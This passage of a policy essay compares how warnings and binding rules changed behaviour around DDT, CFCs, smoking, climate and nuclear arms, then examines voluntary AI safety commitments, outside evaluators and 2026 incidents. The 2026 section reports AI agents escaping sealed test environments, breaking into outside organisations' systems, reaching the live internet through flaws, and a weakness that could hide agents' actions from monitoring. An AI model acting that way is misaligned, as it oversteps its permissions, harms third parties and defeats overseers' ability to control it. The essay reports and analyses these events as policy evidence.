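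Given the timing, public pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, before the freeze movement peaked. Wittner argues in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that the antinuclear outcry was already having an effect that year, when West European leaders pressed Washington to resume talks. But the protesters failed to stop the American deployments in 1983, according to The Nation, and Gorbachev accepted the proposal only in 1986. Even NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns for disarmament, says American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984.

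Protest probably helped bring about the offer, and a new Soviet leader made agreement possible. If the protesters had stopped the deployments, Gorbachev would have had less to gain from the treaty, so their main defeat may have contributed to an outcome they wanted. The treaty was binding and had on-site inspections, but it lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of violations.

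### CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Newspapers explained that this could cause more skin cancer and that spray deodorants were part of the problem.

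American shoppers responded before any federal rule existed, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The household products firm Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all sprays in 1978, after much of the market had already disappeared.

Of the five technologies, CFCs provide the best evidence for voluntary change. The evidence is imperfect because the mid-1970s recession also reduced aerosol sales, Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and companies knew from late 1976 that a federal ban was coming. Shoppers also gave up little, since they could buy roll-on deodorants or pump sprays, and manufacturers could fill cans with hydrocarbon gases that cost less than CFCs.

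Refrigerators had no such easy alternative, and people did not give them up. CFC use in cooling, foam and electronics kept growing, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was back near its 1974 peak. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) reports that Du Pont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes while it expected regulation, largely stopped around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 when the prospect of regulation returned. Public knowledge of the danger hardly changed between 1980 and 1986.

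Du Pont had also promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health by depleting ozone. In early March 1988 it turned down three senators who asked it to keep that promise. Later that month, after a NASA panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic, it announced it would phase CFCs out. By then governments had agreed to halve production, so the company was giving up a shrinking business.

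Governments made that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, and a lawsuit had put the EPA under a deadline to decide on new rules. Du Pont and other American producers preferred an international limit to a purely American one, which would have helped their European rivals. Their preference fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them. Because the public and the largest producer wanted compatible things, the treaty is weak evidence of what public concern could have won against a united industry.

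The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why countries kept to the Montreal Protocol. He reproduces an EPA estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer far into the future. If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. The United States therefore gained from restraint whatever other countries did, unlike a firm in the game between two AI developers, which was worse off if it held back while its rival raced.

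Trade restrictions and money did more to bring other countries into the Montreal Protocol than further warnings could have. These countries had weaker reasons to join, and one that stayed out might have attracted the factories that members were closing. The protocol therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, certain products that contained them. Once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out would lose customers. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (Duncan Brack, 1996) cites South Korea as one country that the trade measures helped bring in. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' costs of switching away from CFCs.

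Members later tightened the limits into a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined. The best test of compliance came in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The rule worked because scientists could measure the gas in the air and a government was willing to act on the result.

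### Smoking after 1964

Economists have studied smoking far more closely than ozone. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in January 1964 that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, a larger change than most campaigns achieve in a decade.

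Behaviour changed more slowly. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, annual cigarette consumption per adult fell 3.5%, from 4,345 in 1963 to 4,194 in 1964, but rose again to 4,287 by 1966. Nicotine is addictive, and companies reassured smokers with filters and later with low-tar brands, which seemed safer.

In *The Effects of the Anti-Smoking Campaign on Cigarette Consumption* (1977), Kenneth Warner found that single events such as the 1964 report had small, temporary effects, but that persistent publicity and the policies that accompanied it had a large cumulative effect. He estimated that without them, consumption per adult in 1975 would have been 20 to 30% higher. A before-and-after comparison misses most of this effect, because smoking was still spreading among women and would probably have kept rising.

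The most intense publicity also depended on a legal rule. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission decided that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements had to give airtime to the case against smoking. Consumption fell by 7% between 1967 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, which ended the broadcasters' obligation to air the replies, and consumption rose by 4% by 1973. Cigarette taxes also went up in the late 1960s, so the anti-smoking advertisements can't account for the whole fall. But the episode suggests that a binding rule can make mass education possible, and that a badly timed one can end it.

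Researchers can estimate the effects of taxes and smoking bans more directly, because states introduced them at different times. *The Economics of Smoking* (2000), by Chaloupka and Warner, reports that most estimates of the price elasticity of cigarette demand lie between −0.3 and −0.5. At −0.4, a tax that raises the price of a pack by 20% reduces consumption by about 8%. *Do Workplace Smoking Bans Reduce Smoking?* (1999), by Evans, Farrelly and Montgomery, found that a ban reduced the share of workers who smoked by about 5 percentage points, and that those who continued smoked about 10% less.

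Some of this apparent effect may come from public opinion, because a state whose residents dislike smoking is more likely to tax it. Philip DeCicca and colleagues measured anti-smoking sentiment in each state in *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (2008). When they controlled for it, prices had only a weak and statistically insignificant effect on whether young people smoked, while sentiment seemed to matter. Prices still affected how much young smokers smoked. The effects of information and law are therefore harder to separate than the individual estimates imply.

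Cigarette consumption per adult fell by only about 5% between 1963 and 1973, when information was the main change. It then halved by 2000, as states raised taxes, restricted smoking indoors and won a $206 billion legal settlement that pushed up prices. The share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Information reduced smoking directly and also made those laws possible, since legislators would have been unlikely to tax and restrict a habit that most voters thought harmless.

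The cigarette companies delayed this by decades. In January 1954 they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, promising to treat their customers' health as a basic responsibility and to cooperate with public health officials. The historian Allan Brandt shows in *The Cigarette Century* (2007) that they instead spent years casting doubt on the science. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states and, for several years, the Federal Trade Commission from requiring stronger ones.

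Smoking is also an easier case for persuasion than AI, because a smoker who believes the warning can protect herself by quitting, whatever anyone else does. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe has no equivalent step and has to rely on changing what a few companies or governments do.

### Climate

Climate change is more like AI in this respect, because one person's restraint does almost nothing to protect them. It became widely known in the United States in the hot summer of 1988, when NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that warming had begun. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (2007), by Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers, reports that 39% of Americans had heard or read about the greenhouse effect in 1986 and 74% in 1990.

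Governments responded in 1992 with a UN convention that set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries. But the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the president never submitted Kyoto for approval. Congress passed its first major climate law in 2022, offering large subsidies for clean energy, and repealed many of them in 2025. Global emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

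Awareness may still have kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. Extra schooling raises green voting, for example, and green parties helped to pass the German law of 2000 that guaranteed high prices for solar power. But awareness alone seems to have had little effect on companies' behaviour. From 1994 American electricity firms could join a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Eric Welch, Allan Mazur and Stuart Bretschneider found in *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities* (2000) that taking part had no effect on the firms' emissions.

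Carbon pricing has done better. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined evaluations of 21 schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. Most of the prices were low. Emissions were typically 5 to 21% lower than they would have been without a price, or 4 to 15% lower after a correction for unpublished studies with disappointing results.

Opponents of climate policy had more to lose than DDT's manufacturers. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy in 1988, and many uses had no affordable alternative. Robert Brulle calculated in *The Climate Lobby* (2018) that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016. The fossil fuel, transport and electricity industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one, as Olson would have expected.

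The alternatives to fossil fuels arrived partly because of law. Gregory Nemet argues in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) that Germany's guaranteed prices created a mass market, which Chinese manufacturers then expanded to supply. Bans on DDT and on CFCs in spray cans were easier to pass because cheap substitutes already existed, whereas a binding subsidy helped make solar power cheap, which has since made other climate laws easier to pass. Governments that want safer AI could similarly pay for better methods of monitoring and control before they require developers to use them.

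### How far the comparison goes

These cases make persuasion look more powerful than it usually is, because people tend to remember the campaigns that won. Suppose campaigners have warned about 100 dangers and 10 of the warnings led to reform. If historians remember eight of the successes and four of the 90 failures, two-thirds of the cases they discuss will be successes, although the real rate was one in ten. The history of leaded petrol is less encouraging. Medical experts warned about it publicly in 1925, but the United States did not finally ban it for road vehicles until 1996. This selection of cases also understates voluntary restraint, because it leaves out recombinant DNA research, where scientists paused their own experiments.

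Each case also happened only once, and many things changed at the same time. Resistant insects, the Berlin crisis, a new Soviet leader and the 1970s recession all affected the outcomes, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Carson's 1962 book. The econometric studies of smoking and carbon pricing are stronger because they compare many places, but they mostly estimate the effects of existing laws and provide less evidence about why legislators passed them.

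Information changed behaviour before the law did where people could easily protect themselves or switch products, as with spray cans and to some extent cigarettes. When producers had valuable uses to defend, the remaining change usually came only after a court ruling, a treaty, a tax or a ban. In most of these cases the public had accepted years earlier that the danger was real, so lack of awareness was no longer the main obstacle.

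Compared with these five technologies, AI is harder to govern in some ways and easier in others. Its worst possible harm is less visible than fallout or a lung tumour, and many researchers dispute how likely it is. A company that has to stop training a more capable model has no close substitute to sell, although it can keep selling its existing models. But a handful of frontier developers are easier to regulate than millions of farms and power stations. CFCs were similar in this respect, because only a few chemical companies produced them.

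| Case | What the public learned, and how | Opponents and their alternatives | Binding lever | What changed before it | What changed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT in the United States | Harm to wildlife, from a bestselling book | Manufacturers and cotton growers; other insecticides and exports | Court order in 1971, EPA ban in 1972 | Use fell by 85%, partly because insects became resistant | Crop use ended apart from emergency exceptions; exports continued |
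| Nuclear tests | Fallout in food, from scientists, news and protest | Military and weapons laboratories; underground tests | Treaty of 1963 | A voluntary halt lasted almost three years, then collapsed | Signatories stopped tests in the atmosphere; the arms race continued |
| Medium-range missiles | The danger of nuclear war, from mass protest and television | Reagan administration and Soviet military; other nuclear weapons | Treaty of 1987 | Presidential rhetoric softened; Gorbachev changed Soviet policy | The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
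| CFC sprays in the United States | Ozone loss and skin cancer, from scientists and news | Chemical companies; cheap gases, pumps and roll-ons | Federal ban in 1978 | Demand for sprays fell by more than half | CFCs disappeared from nearly all sprays |
| Other CFCs | The Antarctic ozone hole, from scientists and news | Chemical companies, especially in Europe; substitutes still in development | Montreal Protocol of 1987, with trade restrictions | Production recovered to near its 1974 peak | Countries phased out production almost completely |
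| Smoking in the United States | Lung cancer, from official reports and broadcasts | Tobacco companies; filters and low-tar brands | Taxes, smoking bans and lawsuits, mostly from the 1970s | Belief changed quickly; consumption fell by about 5% in ten years | Consumption halved between 1973 and 2000 |
| Climate | Global warming, from scientists, news and schools | Fossil fuel and electricity companies; few cheap alternatives at first | Carbon prices and subsidies, unevenly from the 1990s | Awareness spread; emissions kept rising | Emissions fell by roughly 5 to 21% under many carbon prices, compared with no price |

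## What companies do when promises are voluntary

Laws, treaties and taxes were responsible for much of the reduction in fallout, CFCs and smoking. We can test whether pressure achieves similar results without a binding rule by looking at promises that nobody could enforce. Geneticists kept one such promise in the 1970s, and the American chemical industry later made a less successful one.

### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

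In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg had already put off an experiment of the second kind, using a virus that caused tumours in hamsters, after other biologists warned him that the altered bacteria might infect people.

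No laboratory is known to have ignored the letter, although nobody had the power to punish one that did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk, such as filtering the air and using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants.

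Purely voluntary restraint on recombinant DNA research lasted about two years before the NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of funding. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, later lost some of his NIH funding because he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approvals. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines. Most said they would follow them, at a time when Congress was considering bills to make them compulsory, though none of the bills passed.

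The moratorium shows that people can give up work they want to do without being forced to, but it provides little evidence about public persuasion. The scientists persuaded one another before most of the public had heard of the subject, which fits Haas's theory of expert communities better than any theory about mass opinion. They also gave up relatively little. The field was small, the delay was short, and no company was founded to exploit the technique until Genentech in 1976. Even so, fear of the law played some part, because lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be sued if their experiments made anyone ill.

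### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had much more money at stake. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched an American version of Canada's Responsible Care programme and required all its members to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice covering matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but the association set no explicit penalty for those that didn't.

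Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that more than 3,000 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with worse records were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

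The two groups differed from the start, but that should have made members improve faster, because the dirtiest plants usually have the cheapest improvements left to make. King and Lenox's explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a method designed to account for the differences between the groups, and found that membership raised a plant's toxic emissions by about 16%.

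The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, which membership appeared to reduce by about two-thirds. The difference is most likely because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a gradual release of chemicals does neither. Voluntary programmes seem to work better against harms that are visible and expensive for the company itself. An AI agent breaking into another firm's systems is more like an explosion, while a laboratory's unnoticed carelessness in training a model is more like a gradual release.

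### The shadow of hierarchy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations in which the parties agree voluntarily but know that the state could impose terms on them instead. Firms in this position have a reason to keep their promises even if they don't care about their reputations.

Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million, and keeping a voluntary promise would lower the chance of that law from 60% to 40%. Keeping the promise is then worth $100 million to the company on average. If legislators lose interest and the chance of a law falls to 5%, even removing the threat entirely is worth only $25 million. A promise that costs $50 million a year to keep would make sense at first but not later, even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. Du Pont did something similar around 1980, when it dropped its search for CFC substitutes.

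In 1998 the European carmakers' association agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre to 140 by 2008. The Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if they failed. The average for 2008 was about 154 grams, so the threat produced real progress but not enough to meet the target. A 2009 regulation then set a limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for companies that exceeded it, and the average was already below that in 2013. Some of this later reduction appeared only in official tests, because the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened considerably.

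A threat can also produce promises that companies don't mean. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined American factories that had told the government they would police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to follow through if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. If the same is true of AI, regular inspection may do more than warnings from politicians to get companies to keep their voluntary commitments.

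### How companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI at the request of President Biden's White House. The commitments covered subjects such as safety testing, watermarks and the security of model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief would need the weights to copy the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

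They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using documents the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies already like to advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

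Security for model weights was the weakest area, with eleven of the 16 companies scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. With three indicators per company, the maximum total was 48 points. Three companies earned two points each, and the other two that scored above zero can have earned only one each, for a total of eight points, or 17%.

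A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Other scores are probably too generous. Most companies earned full marks for watermarks, but half of the 16 made no images, video or audio to watermark. A company could also earn a point for one helpful step while doing something else that worked against that step.

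The audit can't show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without promising anything, and nobody scored the companies in 2022 for comparison. The results do suggest that companies keep promises more readily when the promised action is cheap, good for business or already under way.

### Seoul and the end of Anthropic's pause pledge

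In May 2024, 16 companies made a potentially more expensive promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a policy defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

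METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, so about three-fifths of the 20 signatories had completed the first and easiest step roughly on time. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

It is harder to say whether companies followed the policies they published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short account of the model's safety testing about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent about such tests, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results and gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

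Anthropic had gone further than most companies before Seoul. In its September 2023 safety policy, it promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

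The new condition releases Anthropic from the pledge when the race is close, which is when keeping it would hurt the company most. The same problem arises in the two-firm game. The new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing reports on the risks of its models, so the company kept or extended its promises to disclose information while weakening its promise to stop. People persuaded by the original pledge could criticise the change but had no way to reverse it.

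### The pauses of 2026

Within about six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service it used for training the same day. For the next two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on the latest models it planned to release.

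In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after tests suggested that they might have advanced hacking abilities. Computing power for these models fell by about 59% in the following week, but computing power for other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. If the Astra models had been using a quarter of the company's computing power, the cut would have freed about 15% of the total and the other models would have taken up about 13%, so overall use would have fallen by only 2%. Restricting work on one model can reduce the immediate danger from it without slowing the company much.

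Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At the end of August the company announced it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

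OpenAI paused training again for 11 days in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October.

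No law required these costly decisions, but each followed a specific failure that the company had to fix for its own sake. OpenAI shut down its training service on the day it discovered the problem, before the public could have reacted. It also faced growing legal risk. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and some of them might sue.

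Public pressure may have affected what the companies disclosed more than what they did. Even its effect on disclosure was limited, because OpenAI resumed training 22 days before announcing it on 23 October. The day before the announcement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

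### The pledge to let evaluators in

AI companies had worked with outside testers for years, as OpenAI described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), but usually on terms the companies controlled. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of a new OpenAI model in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text.

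In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match this. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depended on their findings and no other significant business with the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, added in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators' findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

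Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet all these conditions. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access, which only METR had reached. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

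On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo would look for signs that models were working against their developers. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, as described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire would mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's terms, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and related posts, were narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

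| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Internal access | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff whom the company has not approved |
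| What stays off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may criticise | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of what employees say | Publishable, subject to the same redactions | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

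In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages. The same report quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, who accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

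The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as honouring the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise from September. Because Altman had used a specific phrase in public, critics could compare the result with it, which would have been harder with a vaguer promise.

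The programmes are still the best recent evidence that companies can change their practices without binding rules. In June an evaluator needed OpenAI's approval to publish. By November both companies had agreed to let at least some evaluators report unfavourable findings, though no statute required it. Public argument by researchers and one company's chief executive probably helped shape the form of the change.

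OpenAI was under other pressures too. Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face incident had shown that the company could not always control its agents. By early October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the whole industry. California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced the November agreements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents. The lawsuit itself is unlikely to have caused the agreements, since Altman had made the pledge two months before and Transluce had announced its agreement on 13 November, but OpenAI may well have expected legal trouble.

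These pressures can't easily explain why Anthropic gave METR more access than OpenAI gave Apollo. Both companies had suffered serious incidents, signed the same accord and come under the same federal investigation. The difference suggests that their managers had real discretion, and whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on how much one trusts them.

Companies also give up fairly little by granting access. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to fix a serious problem. METR can publish what it finds, apart from the redactions, but has to rely on somebody with more power to act on it.

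### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September included outside audits among its four layers of control. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that such audits are familiar in banking and other regulated industries. In those industries, a regulator usually decides what the auditor has to examine, but the accord named no federal agency to supervise the audits.

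The companies had no common timetable for two months. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

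None of these deadlines had arrived when the companies agreed to them, so the evaluator programmes are the accord's main record so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both linked their programmes to the accord, but their chief executives had promised the programmes more than two weeks before it existed. Both companies could probably meet the auditor deadline with their existing arrangements. The January standards may be a better test, particularly for signatories that have published less about their own controls.

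Public concern gave the White House a reason to hold the meeting. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) places the meeting amid rising worry about AI safety and growing calls for regulation after the summer's incidents. Years of earlier warnings had not produced such an agreement from Trump.

The companies received mixed signals about whether a law would follow. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the framework binding. A law became a more serious prospect in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. The companies agreed to the dates a month after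 the election, and the last deadline falls in the new Congress's first month. This timing fits the shadow of hierarchy, in which the threat of a law leads companies to cooperate voluntarily, although the administration might have asked for a timetable whoever had won.

Liability gives the companies another reason to take part. In a negligence case, a company can cite its compliance with an industry standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the other side can use a failure to comply against it. The FTC has also long brought deception cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. It is uncertain whether the FTC could do the same to a company that neglected the accord, because the promises are loosely worded and consumers may not have relied on them. More precise January standards would make such a case easier to bring, which gives the companies' lawyers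 a reason to keep the wording vague.

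## Warnings, incidents and AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Several American states and the European Union have passed AI laws that, unlike the White House accord, are binding, though legislators have weakened or postponed some of them. The dates establish what came before each decision but are weaker evidence of what caused it, because warnings, incidents and lobbying often came within weeks of one another.

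### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose the pause if companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer announced a pause, no government ordered one, and in July Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI.

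In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it with several hundred experts. The statement named no policy, so signing it committed them to little.

Governments acted over the next six months. The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments in July, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November. Biden's order used an existing law to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The letters probably helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story, and the White House had called in the heads of AI companies on 4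 May, before the extinction statement.

Biden's reporting rule was binding, but it rested on an executive order that any later president could revoke. Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. He later described the order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived in California, where legislators used it to define which models their bills would cover.

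In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Seven weeks later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Greg Casar co-sponsors a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law.

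Employees of the AI companies published the fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 of them urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

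The employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so its reception can't be separated from the incident. It also competed for attention with a statement about AI's economic consequences that more than 200 economists, researchers and executives had released on 13 July. The law firm CMS summarises that statement in *We Must Act Now* (2026). The White House accord came two months after the letter, but it dealt with controls and audits inside companies and provided no means of slowing the whole industry.

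The letters with the largest demands were the least successful. Officials never adopted the pause or the ban, but they responded to the extinction statement and the employees' letter with mostly voluntary measures. Four letters are too few to establish a pattern, and the political climate changed between them. Still, they suggest that signatures alone rarely get officials to impose a burden on companies. In California, some of the same campaigners tried to impose such a burden through a bill.

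### SB 1047 and SB 53

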